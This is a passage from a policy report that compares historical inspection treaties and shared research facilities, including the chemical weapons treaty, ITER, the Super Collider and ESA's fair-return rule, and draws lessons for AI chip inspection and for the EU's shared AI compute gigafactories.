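Nuclear companies also had a practical reason to accept inspection by then. The same memorandum warned that, because of the American position, West German plants could not count indefinitely on fuel supplies under Euratom safeguards alone. *Bericht und Antrag des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (Bangemann, Birrenbach and colleagues, 1974) reported that the parliamentary committee's majority expected political and economic harm if West Germany refused to ratify. The likely harm from refusing had grown while inspection had become less intrusive, and it is hard to say which change mattered more. West Germany completed ratification on 2 May 1975, three days before a review conference that only members could attend.

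### The chemical industry asks for a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, and it subjects ordinary commercial plants to inspection because many weapons ingredients have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. An American ink supplier with no connection to weapons might therefore have to report its production and admit inspectors.

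The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group for large American producers, nevertheless backed the treaty. Its experts had advised negotiators for more than a decade, and member companies had hosted trial inspections, so they knew roughly what they were accepting. They were also used to environmental and workplace safety inspections. They didn't sell chemical weapons, so the ban took no product away from them. Complying would likely take staff time and some paperwork, and might expose a trade secret.

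Trade limits on non-members made staying out of the treaty costly. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how closely they relate to weapons. From April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, members could no longer trade second-list chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, with non-members. They also had to demand end-use certificates when exporting third-list chemicals to non-members. If the United States had stayed out, a German factory could have bought a second-list chemical from a British supplier but not from an American one.

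The association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales. Critics thought the figure was inflated, and the association, which was lobbying for the treaty, had an obvious reason to choose a large number. The loss would also have been only about 1 percent of the industry's roughly $60 billion in annual exports. But the costs of inspection were small too, and the affected companies already had a trade association in Washington.

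The calculation was different for smaller firms. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a drug company, told senators that large companies cope well with regulation and can even benefit when it keeps out smaller rivals. The administration expected about 2,000 companies to file declarations, most of which would never be inspected, and opponents predicted that the burden would fall on many more. However, the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had many small specialty producers as members, also supported ratification.

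Trade statistics were less persuasive to critics who objected on constitutional grounds. They argued that forcing a company to admit foreign inspectors could violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and that the loss of a trade secret could be a taking of private property without compensation. These objections would remain even if every other country obeyed the treaty.

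The treaty's provisions for managed access were meant to address the fear of losing secrets. They matter most in a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and can limit chemical analysis to a search for banned or listed substances. The inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that reports only whether a sample matches a chemical on a list. The host must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that anything it hides is innocent.

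That duty is meant to stop managed access from becoming an excuse. A company might cover a control panel and then offer production records or a sample from the pipe behind it. It is unclear how well this would work against a determined cheat, because no member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Nearly all the practical experience comes from routine visits to declared plants.

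The chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change between the Senate's first attempt to approve it and its second. In September 1996 the Clinton administration asked the Senate to postpone the vote because it feared losing. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had just raised doubts about the treaty. In April 1997 the Senate approved it, with 29 Republicans and all 45 Democrats in favour. Industry lobbying may have been necessary for approval, but it was plainly not enough in 1996.

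By 1997, senators could no longer assume that refusing to ratify would leave everything as it was. Hungary had become the 65th country to ratify the previous October, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. A country that stayed out would have no seat on the treaty's executive council and none of its citizens among the inspectors, and it would eventually face trade restrictions.

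The treaty's supporters also had to deal with Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who opposed it and could delay it. Helms had long wanted to fold several independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department, and President Clinton announced such a reorganisation on 18 April, six days before the vote. In return for this concession, Helms allowed the treaty to reach the floor, but he still voted against it. Clinton's negotiators probably couldn't have got more from him.

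Most of the remaining work went into the 28 conditions attached to the Senate's approval. Under one, if a company refused entry, American officials had to seek an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Another barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. A third capped the annual American contribution to the inspection organisation at $25 million unless Congress agreed to more.

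The Senate struck five further conditions, including one that would have delayed American ratification until Russia ratified and another that would have required changes to the treaty's articles on sharing technology. These would have made approval depend on decisions in other countries. Clinton instead promised Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, that he would consider withdrawing if other members used those articles to spread chemical weapons technology. Dole endorsed the treaty the day before the vote, and Lott announced his support on the day of the vote.

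Some of the protections weakened the inspections. The implementing law, which Congress didn't pass until October 1998, lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Inspectors first reached American commercial plants in 2000, three years after ratification. The conditions probably helped win votes in Washington, but they put other countries at some disadvantage. A suspicious government could reasonably point to the American exceptions and demand its own.

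### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but contains no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The 210-page final draft, from March 2001, combined declarations of relevant sites with announced visits and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other governments that the United States could not accept it, even with further changes.

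American drug companies had campaigned for years against the visits. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had endorsed the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it did not oppose all arms inspections. But it considered biological inspections much more dangerous. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a visitor who obtained a few living cells could grow more of them, which isn't possible with a stolen chemical sample.

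The companies also worried that a visit would suggest to the public that they made weapons, and that inspectors could contaminate sterile production areas. Some of these concerns came from experience, as Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the company was unhappy with the visits.

The trade association accepted the need to investigate serious allegations, but wanted an investigation to go ahead only if a majority of the protocol's executive council voted for it. Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. If half the council abstained or was undecided, a chemical inspection would therefore still go ahead, but a biological investigation might not. The industry opposed routine visits to plants under no suspicion even more firmly.

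Trial inspections suggested that managed access could address many of the commercial fears. Britain ran several at biological facilities, and other countries, including Australia, Brazil, Canada and the Netherlands, took part in trials of their own. Hosts could generally protect their secrets while giving visitors enough information to judge whether a plant's equipment matched its stated purpose. The American government ran far fewer trials, even after Congress called for them in a 1999 law, so American companies had less reason to change their minds.

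A company could learn from these trials whether inspectors would discover its production methods. But because the hosts cooperated and none was hiding a weapons programme, a security agency couldn't learn whether inspectors would catch a host that lied.

That was the government's separate objection, and it had some force. Nuclear inspectors can compare the kilograms that enter a plant with the kilograms that leave. They can't do the same for biological agents, because a tiny culture can grow into a large one within days, and the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. Iraq had disguised its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, as an animal feed plant. United Nations inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol offered, but they still needed four years of persistent work and evidence of suspicious imports before Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological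 weapons.

Mahley said that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. These objections may both have been sincere, but they were in tension, because a draft that satisfied one would have tended to make the other worse. During the negotiations, American officials had sought limits on visits, partly to protect companies and military research, and those limits made violations harder to detect under the final text.

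Security agencies also had secrets unrelated to drug companies. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been conducting classified biodefence projects, including one that built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. Officials considered the work legal and defensive, but the agencies running it would still have been uncomfortable declaring it to an international body, regardless of industry lobbying.

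The executive branch made the decision, under a new president who had ordered a review of the draft. No senator had to vote, and companies, security agencies and officials who doubted the whole enterprise all wanted roughly the same result, so the industry's influence is difficult to measure. The change of president does not fully explain the decision, because the Clinton administration had also been divided about visits. Other governments could in theory have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to. Washington faced no pressure to reconsider comparable to the chemical treaty's deadline or trade limits.

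### The test ban and the Senate's timetable

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. In the United States, it most directly affected the staff of Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore, the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons and certify their reliability. Like companies, the laboratories had jobs, budgets and expertise at stake, though they had no commercial product to protect. Unlike most companies, they could also expect senators to ask them whether the treaty was safe.

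The United States had already stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but the treaty would have made it much harder to start again. In 1995 President Clinton had tried to settle the laboratories' concerns with a programme that would maintain weapons using computer simulations, laboratory experiments and careful inspection of ageing parts. By 1999 it cost about $4.5 billion a year. He also promised to be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify an important weapon without testing it.

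This was a generous side payment to the laboratories, but senators, not the laboratories, voted on the treaty. The laboratories' directors testified on 7 October 1999 that the new programme was promising but that they could not guarantee its success. Paul Robinson of Sandia was especially worried that other countries would carry out very small tests while the United States obeyed the ban. This testimony gave senators who already distrusted the treaty enough reason to vote against it. Pete Domenici of New Mexico voted no, although his state had two of the laboratories and he had fought hard for their budgets.

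Doubts about verification also counted against the treaty. It provided for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations, designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and for on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved. Supporters argued that smaller secret tests would have little military value. Shortly before the debate, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not confidently identify very small tests at Russia's Arctic site. These claims could both be true, because the two sides disagreed about how much a small undetected test would matter.

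The timetable hurt the treaty's chances at least as much. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and Helms refused for two years to hold hearings on it. He wanted the Senate to consider the Kyoto climate agreement and changes to a missile defence treaty first. Meanwhile, Jon Kyl of Arizona and other opponents quietly counted votes. Democrats had been demanding action and finally threatened to hold up other business. Lott then surprised them by offering a quick vote, and they accepted on 1 October 1999.

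Opponents already had more than the 34 votes they needed to block the treaty. The administration now had less than two weeks to win over senators it had barely spoken to about it. Negotiations over conditions for the chemical weapons treaty had lasted for months, but this time the administration had hardly any chance to find out what undecided Republicans wanted.

Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But the agreement on the timetable required unanimous consent for a delay, and a few opponents refused it, so the vote went ahead. The treaty failed on 13 October, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Only four Republicans supported it.

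A better timetable alone probably wouldn't have produced 67 votes. The two parties were badly divided after Clinton's impeachment, and many Republicans sincerely thought the country would need to test again. But the treaty might have stayed pending instead of being formally defeated, leaving time to work out conditions on verification and the laboratories. Funding the institutions that stood to lose from it did little good without a separate effort to persuade the senators who listened to them.

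### Limits of the comparison with AI

Four cases can't show which factor decides the fate of an inspection agreement. All four are famous and left unusually full records. Three concern the United States, and those took place within five years of each other, with some of the same senators. Any scheme that opponents stopped before it became a treaty text is missing from the list.

The cases also differ in too many ways to show why the votes differed. The chemical treaty had industry support, trade limits and a deadline, and it was largely the work of Republican administrations. The test ban had none of these. Party loyalty, the consequences of staying out and the strength of the verification could each explain the different votes. Comparing the two attempts to pass the chemical treaty is more informative because the industry's position stayed the same, but several other things changed in the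 seven months between them.

Official records can also reflect the interests of the people who produced them. Ungerer was assessing rules he had helped to negotiate, Hughes was reporting on critics of his own government's policy, and trade associations were presenting their members' interests as persuasively as they could. The German votes are better evidence because members of parliament had to vote separately on the treaty and on inspection. No comparable pair of votes exists for the American treaties.

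AI companies would probably have more to lose than chemical companies did. The chemical treaty banned weapons that its commercial supporters didn't sell, and inspection was a side effect. A ceiling on AI training would restrict AI companies' main product and expose them to inspection. The weapons laboratories are a closer comparison in this respect, and even billions of dollars for alternative work did not make them enthusiastic supporters.

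An inspector may need to examine an AI company's main asset. In a fuel plant, inspectors could measure the uranium without examining the manufacturing process. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who copies it has most of what the company spent its money to create. That makes it more like a drug company's microbe than a chemical plant's pipes. Managed access could still help if inspectors can check how chips are used without seeing the model or the training methods, but that depends on technical work, and the older treaties can't show whether it will succeed.

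Equal exposure would also mean something different for AI. In 1967 the powerful states could offer their civil plants for inspection knowing that inspectors would seldom come, because the treaty was mainly meant to restrain other countries. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and a serious agreement would have to inspect them first. A symbolic offer might reassure firms in smaller countries that their American competitors faced the same rules, but it would do little for a rival government that wanted to know what those American companies were training.

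Trade limits may also be harder to reproduce for AI. American chemical makers feared exclusion because enough other countries had ratified the treaty to bring it into force without the United States. Trade limits would be a much weaker threat to American companies under an AI agreement that left out the United States, because those companies and their suppliers control so much of the technology. The threat would be more credible against companies in countries that depend on imported chips, as West German reactors depended on imported fuel.

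## Budget and treaty records: regions, firms and shared facilities

An inspection treaty requires companies to let outsiders in, while the main burden of a shared facility is its cost. Legislators from regions that don't get the building may well ask what their voters are paying for. Governments have built or tried to build many such facilities, and the budget votes, audits and treaty texts show fairly clearly who objected and when.

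### The Super Collider while every state could win

The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's most powerful particle accelerator, smashing beams of protons together in a tunnel more than 50 miles around. President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, puts the local gain at 5,000 to 8,000 jobs. Twenty-five states proposed 43 sites, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

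While states were competing to host the Super Collider, a bill to authorise it had more than 260 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, where 218 votes make a majority. But Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico warned physicists that this support might dwindle once some states learned they had lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apathy Spells Trouble for the Super Collider, Scientists Told*. At a separate meeting, several governors promised to support the project wherever it went, but all of them campaigned for their own states, the Los Angeles Times' *Bizarre Marriage of Science, Politics* reports.

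States also competed with money. Domenici persuaded the Senate to vote that the site should be chosen for its quality, not for what a state offered to pay. Small states backed him, and big ones like Texas and Illinois objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to End Bidding War for $4.4-Billion Nuclear Project*. Texas still promised $1 billion, and Kevles notes that no other state did. A National Academy of Sciences committee had also ranked the Texas site outstanding on every major criterion.

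One early proposal would have put the ring partly in upstate New York and partly in Canada and run it on cheap Canadian electricity. Physics Today reports that the Energy Department ruled out the proposal because it would have had an unfair advantage over sites inside a single state. To keep the domestic contest fair, the department turned away a possible foreign partner. It later spent years looking for foreign partners.

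### After Texas won

The department chose Waxahachie, Texas, on 10 November 1988, two days after George Bush, who called Texas home, won the presidential election. Senators from Arizona and Illinois, two of the losing finalists, immediately wanted the choice reviewed. In a passage that Jacobs (2012) reproduces, the physicist Steven Weinberg recalled a senator telling him before the decision that a hundred senators favoured the collider but only two would once it had a site, and Weinberg thought the senator "wasn't far wrong".

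The votes in Congress suggest that he was quite far wrong, at least for the first few years. These are the main House votes on whether to continue:

| House vote | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | 330 | 93 | 78% |
| May 1990 | 309 | 109 | 74% |
| June 1992 | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| June 1993 | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| October 1993 | 143 | 282 | 34% |

The Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Money to Build Super Collider* reports the first vote, in which the House refused to remove $110 million for starting construction, seven months after Texas won the collider. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* (1990) records the second vote. Most members had little reason to fight for the collider after losing the site, but they didn't yet have a strong reason to cancel it.

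The official cost estimate for the collider rose to $8.25 billion, and by 1993 the likely cost was close to $11 billion. A 1990 budget law capped total spending on domestic programmes, so money for the collider now had to come from other programmes. Nobel laureates in other branches of physics testified against it. The Cold War ended, and with it the argument that American physics had to stay ahead of Soviet physics. Auditors reported poor management. The 1992 election brought more than a hundred new members into the House, many of whom had promised to cut spending, and the new members opposed the collider by almost three to one. But Kevles points out that returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111.

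The historian Michael Riordan thinks the split over the Superconducting Super Collider was regional rather than partisan. In *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (2017), he describes northern states like Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin reacting against Texas and Louisiana for getting more than their fair share. The member-by-member list in the American Institute of Physics's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) largely supports him. Texans cast at least 28 of the 150 votes for the collider in June 1993, while members from those four northern states, which had 64 seats, cast nine.

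The same list allows a rough test of whether losing the site affected votes. The six losing finalists, Illinois, Michigan, Arizona, Colorado, North Carolina and Tennessee, held 69 seats and cast 14 votes for the collider. That is about one in five, compared with about one in three in the other states outside Texas. The difference is moderate, and the reasons Riordan gives may explain the votes of Illinois and Michigan. All seven members from Alabama supported the collider, including Tom Bevill, who chaired the subcommittee that handled its budget.

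The laboratory tried to build support by spreading its purchases. It boasted of 20,000 orders in 46 states, worth nearly $800 million in total, or about $40,000 each. Physics Today reports that most of the orders were too small to convince legislators that their constituents would profit. Five states received the vast majority of the procurement money. Jim Slattery of Kansas, who led the opposition with Sherwood Boehlert of New York, told the House that most states would pay far more than they got back.

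A large contract in an influential senator's state did help win support. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired both Senate panels responsible for the collider, originally opposed it. He became its most important defender after General Dynamics, a military contractor, committed to making magnets at a factory in his state. Johnston also developed a genuine enthusiasm for the physics, so the factory may not have been the only reason. The Senate supported the project until the end, by 57 to 42 in its last vote.

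The House kept the space station by a single vote, the day before it voted to end the collider. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) suggests that the station survived that budget season because it supported more jobs in more places than the collider did.

On 19 October 1993 the House sent the spending bill back with instructions to terminate the collider, and the Senate gave way. The federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, and contractors had dug about a fifth of the tunnel. When money is plentiful, other regions can apparently tolerate a project they failed to win. But a project that needs a new appropriation every year will eventually face a tight budget, and by then it needs support from more than one region.

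### Why the foreign money never came

The government had assured Congress that a third of the cost of the Superconducting Super Collider would come from outside the federal budget. In January 1991 the Energy Department set a target of $1.7 billion from other countries. By the end of September 1992 it had received about $15 million in pledges and contributions, less than 1 percent of the target, according to a report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992).

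Most of this was a discount. The laboratory valued one Chinese-built component at $7.7 million, its estimate of the American price, and agreed to pay China $3.2 million for it. It counted the other $4.5 million as China's contribution. GAO considered this method appropriate, but it was clearly not going to raise $1.7 billion.

Talks with South Korea broke down over what each side would get. The Koreans offered 240 person-years of scientific work, which the department valued at $30 million, and wanted the work to train their scientists and engineers. American officials replied that the collider shouldn't be just a training ground, and asked South Korea to donate a set of magnets worth $40 million to $50 million instead. Korean companies were willing to donate a $400,000 prototype if they were paid for the rest, or at least guaranteed a chance to bid. The department refused both conditions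 and was considering building the magnets in Illinois.

The department needed more than $1 billion from Japan. Japanese officials told GAO that they first wanted to see strong support from the administration and Congress, but opponents in Congress were citing the lack of foreign money as a reason to withdraw support. Neither side seemed able to go first, especially as President Bush never asked Japan's leaders directly.

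European governments had mostly committed their physics money to CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. A deeper problem was that Reagan had launched the collider to restore American leadership in particle physics, so foreign governments would have been paying to become junior partners, as Riordan (2016) argues. Kevles found that members of Congress were torn between wanting foreign money and not wanting to give up jobs or technological spin-offs to economic competitors.

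CERN's governing council, where the member states' ministries sit, took a different approach and withheld approval of its own large accelerator until non-member countries had committed money and materials. By 1996 the project had firm backing from more than 20 nations, and it didn't face an annual vote on whether to continue. It also ran well over budget but survived. Riordan concludes that the American collider was too big for one country. Kevles puts much less weight on the missing foreign money than on the loss of a national security purpose and the concentration of local benefits. The votes fit Kevles's account slightly better, because the House backed the collider comfortably in 1989 and 1990, when the project had almost no foreign money.

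### The American exit from ITER, and the return

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. The United States joined the design work but withdrew in 1998 over the project's management and projected cost, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). The remaining partners redesigned the reactor and made it much cheaper. President George W. Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would rejoin.

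Shortly before, five House members had written to the energy secretary in favour of rejoining ITER, in a letter that AIP reprints. They included Boehlert and Ralph Hall, a Texan who had defended the Super Collider. Boehlert hadn't changed his mind about expensive science. He had told a hearing in 1994 that he liked the idea of joining CERN's next accelerator, and ITER was a similar deal, with the United States eventually paying about a tenth of the construction cost.

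A foreign site also meant that no American state had lost anything, but with no winning state either, ITER had no equivalent of the Texas delegation. Congress was careful with the money from the start, and under a law set out in the U.S. Code (2014), the government couldn't spend anything on construction until 120 days after sending Congress the final agreement. In the mid-2010s Senate appropriators tried to end American funding, but the House kept it going.

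### Cadarache against Rokkasho

The ITER reactor originally had four candidate sites, one each in Canada, France, Spain and Japan. The European Union first had to choose between the French and Spanish sites. On 26 November 2003 its research ministers unanimously chose Cadarache, in France, and Spain received the agency that would manage Europe's contributions, as ITER's *28 June 2005* recounts. The Canadian group withdrew the next month because it lacked government support, which left Cadarache and Rokkasho, in northern Japan. The United States and South Korea backed Japan, while Russia and China backed France.

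The deadlock lasted a year and a half. In November 2004 the European Union suggested that it might build the reactor with only China and Russia, which ITER describes as "part threat, part actual prospect". This seems to have made the parties more serious about settling, since Japan might have ended up with neither the site nor a share of the work if it had kept refusing.

European and Japanese negotiators then agreed on what the loser would get before the host was formally chosen, which the Americans had not done with the Super Collider. A paper dated 5 May 2005 set out the roles of "the Host" and "the non-Host", and the six parties attached it to their decision for Cadarache on 28 June. In principle, each side had a reason to be generous to the non-host because it might end up in that role, but both probably had a good idea of the outcome by May, so the method deserves only limited credit.

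Under the Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005), the host would pay half the construction cost, then estimated at €4.6 billion, and the other five parties would each pay a tenth. Japan would therefore pay a tenth but supply 20 percent of the staff. Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general and accept voting rules that prevented it from dominating the council. It would also support Japan's bid to host a demonstration power plant if the partners ever built one together.

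Japan also got research facilities. Europe and Japan would each put ¥46 billion, or €339 million, into joint fusion projects in Japan, according to the European Commission in EU Monitor. Europe's contribution was worth about 7 percent of the reactor's estimated construction cost.

Reports differ on how much of ITER's industrial contract work Europe would give up to Japan. Physics Today's *Deal puts ITER in Europe, compensates Japan* says Japan would get 20 percent of the contracts, half of that from Europe's share. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* describes a transfer of up to a tenth of Europe's procurement, which would be half as large a concession. In both accounts, Japanese companies would receive work that European taxpayers were paying for.

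None of this was especially expensive compared with losing a major partner. But the same practice of giving every partner something has made the reactor harder to build. Members mostly contribute components made at home, and they divided up even single parts of the machine. Europe is making five of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel and South Korea four, and the sections have to fit together almost perfectly. In 2006 the partners expected to switch the reactor on in 2016. The current plan, from 2024, has research operations starting in 2034. Work-sharing is not to blame for the whole delay, since fusion is difficult and there were other causes.

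### Deep-sea mining and compulsory technology transfer

Korea wanted training from the Super Collider, and ITER's members wanted experience making fusion components. The seabed rules in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention went much further, because they would have required private companies to equip a competitor.

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor outside any country's waters. The convention declared this seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining there. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one to the applicant and keep the other for the Enterprise or a developing country.

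The Enterprise would start with no equipment, so every contract had to commit the contractor to providing its own technology, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise couldn't find suitable technology on the open market. If another firm owned part of the contractor's technology, the contractor had to get the same commitment from that firm or avoid using that part. These obligations would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

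The mining companies would have been paid for their technology, but they objected because they would no longer be the only ones to have it. Kennecott, Lockheed, US Steel and other American firms had joined international groups that spent years learning to collect the lumps from several kilometres down. Under the convention, they would help set up a rival, which would receive a mine site surveyed at their expense and start-up money from governments, half of it in interest-free loans. They would also pay an annual fee of $1 million and accept production limits meant to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

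Earlier American governments had accepted some of this. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, offered to help finance the Enterprise in return for guaranteed access for private companies. In 1981 the Reagan administration stopped to review the whole text and replaced the leading American negotiators. In January 1982 Reagan asked for changes, including an end to compulsory transfer of private technology. He also objected that the United States had too little say in the Authority and that amendments could bind it without the Senate's consent. He didn't get enough of what he wanted, and the United States voted no on 30 April, when the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

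Most other industrial countries stayed out too, which left the Enterprise without the governments that were supposed to finance it. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, its supporters agreed to rewrite the mining rules. The new agreement ended compulsory technology transfer, so the Enterprise would have to buy the technology it needed or form joint ventures. Governments no longer had to fund its first mine. The agreement also removed the production limits and the annual fee, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined.

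This gave the objecting industry nearly everything it could have hoped for. It was also easy to win, because metal prices had been lower than expected and nobody expected to mine the seabed soon. The United States signed the agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention in October 1994. Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee the following January and refused to consider it. The committee approved it under other chairmen in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it.

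In 2012 Lockheed Martin, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute all supported joining the Law of the Sea treaty. By July, 34 Republican senators had said they would vote no, enough to defeat it. They objected to paying royalties to an international body on some offshore oil and gas, submitting to international tribunals, and having an authority over the seabed at all. Mining technology was no longer among their complaints. Industry support had also failed to secure enough Senate votes for the chemical weapons treaty in 1996.

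Staying out of the convention has also been fairly easy for the United States. American governments treat its navigation rules as customary law, which applies without ratification, and a 1980 statute lets the government license American companies to mine the seabed on its own authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up those licences. Lockheed argued in 2012 that it couldn't justify a huge investment without internationally recognised rights to a site, but that problem affects few voters or senators.

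A government that pays into a shared facility knows roughly what it is giving up, and it can cap its contribution or stop paying. Shared technology can't be taken back once a competitor has learned to use it, and most of the loss falls on a few firms. By Olson's reasoning, those firms should fight much harder than taxpayers would. Objections to ITER, where no company was yet selling fusion power, were mostly about cost and location.

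Shared AI compute could be set up with or without requiring companies to transfer technology. Members can use a pool of chips without receiving the chip designs or anyone's trained models, much as visiting physicists use an accelerator. An agreement that also required leading laboratories to hand over models or training methods, even at a fair price, would look more like the 1982 mining rules. The 1994 arrangement of purchases and joint ventures would probably get more cooperation from the companies, although poorer members would gain less from it.

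### Fair return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency has found a way to stop its members asking what they get for their money. Its founding convention contains a rule that people usually call fair return or geographical return. Each state has a return coefficient:

return coefficient = the state's share of the value of all contracts ÷ the state's share of all contributions

A country that pays 10 percent of the budget and whose firms win 10 percent of the contracts has a coefficient of 1, the ideal for every member. The convention required the agency to take special measures if a country's coefficient fell below 0.8, and members have since raised that floor. The agency also weights contracts by technological interest, so that a country's share can't consist entirely of low-technology work such as concrete and fencing.

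Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A pays 50 percent of a programme's costs, B pays 30 percent and C pays 20 percent. The agency has already placed contracts worth €450 million with firms in A, €270 million with firms in B and €135 million with firms in C, for a total of €855 million. A company in A bids €40 million for the last contract, and a company in C bids €45 million.

If the cheaper bidder wins, the programme costs €895 million. Country C's firms get 15.1 percent of the contracts while the country pays 20 percent of the bill, so its coefficient is about 0.75. If the company in C wins, the programme costs €900 million and C's firms get €180 million, or 20 percent. All three countries then have a coefficient of 1.

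The rule has cost the members €5 million, but its effects on them differ greatly. C's government pays an extra €1 million, and its industry gains a €45 million order. A's government pays an extra €2.5 million, and its industry loses €40 million of work. C's finance minister can now defend the programme to parliament fairly easily, but to do the same, A's minister has to believe that C would otherwise pay less or leave.

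That belief seems reasonable, because much of the agency's work is in optional programmes that each government can join or decline, and a small country with no prospect of contracts could keep its money. In November 2025 the members promised a record €22.1 billion, up from €16.9 billion three years earlier. Fear of Russia and doubts about relying on American satellites surely explain part of the increase. The Super Collider's laboratory also spread its orders among states, but it never guaranteed any state a share in proportion to what its taxpayers paid.

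The costs are harder to measure, because nobody can observe what the same programme would have cost without the rule. An early warning came from Europa, a rocket that European governments developed in the 1960s under an earlier organisation. It never put a satellite into orbit. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, with weak central control over how the stages fitted together.

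Companies in 13 countries build Ariane 6, the agency's current large rocket. The rocket works, but it first flew in July 2024, four years late, and by then the members had agreed to subsidise its operation by up to €340 million a year. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed the return rule for fragmenting the space industry and recommended phasing out the rule. Ariane 6 would be expensive wherever it was built, though, because it flies far less often than its American competitor.

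The agency is trying a different order for small rockets. In 2025 it picked five companies by competition, then asked governments how much they wanted to contribute. A country's payments still roughly match its contracts, but the competition determines which companies are eligible. A good company can still lose out if its government won't pay.

Fair return also assumes that each member has firms able to do some of the work, which is a serious difficulty for AI computing. Chips account for much of the cost of an AI data centre, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and has them made in Taiwan. A European pool could share out contracts for construction, cooling, electricity and software, but a large part of the money would go to suppliers outside the member states. Allocating computing time in proportion to contributions, as LUMI does, gives a member something even when its firms win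 no contracts, but its legislators then have no local factory to show voters.

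## A working case of shared compute: the European Union's AI gigafactories

European governments already share supercomputers and are now trying to share AI data centres many times larger. EuroHPC runs both efforts, with many of the same members. The supercomputers are in daily use, but EuroHPC hasn't chosen a site for any of the data centres, almost two years after the European Commission announced the plan to build them.

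### How LUMI divides the cost and the time

LUMI, the supercomputer in Kajaani, cost a little over €200 million, including several years of running costs. EuroHPC paid half. Finland paid about €50 million, and Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland paid the rest. The Netherlands joined later. EuroHPC owns the machine, and Finland's national computing centre operates it.

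Belgium contributed about €15.5 million to LUMI, which entitles it to roughly 7.5 percent of the computing time. LUMI has nearly 12,000 graphics processors. Running all year without interruption, they would supply about 104 million processor-hours, and Belgium's share would be about 7.8 million. The Belgian authorities distribute those hours under their own rules, and Belgian researchers send their work to Kajaani over the network.

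EuroHPC gives out its own half through competitions open to researchers across the Union. A Bulgarian scientist can therefore win time on LUMI even though Bulgaria isn't a contributing country. A government that stays out gets no guaranteed share, but its scientists can still compete for time.

These are small sums for a national budget, which probably helps. Belgium's entire contribution to LUMI is less than a sixth of the minimum expected from a country hosting a gigafactory.

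### What the Union is offering

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and EuroHPC opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. The call covers up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the Union and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion.

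A gigafactory would belong to the private consortium that builds and runs it. EuroHPC and the participating states would be customers, promising to buy computing time for five years. The terms for the two sizes come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) (JU stands for Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC's legal form):

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of winners | 4 | 3 |
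| Chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
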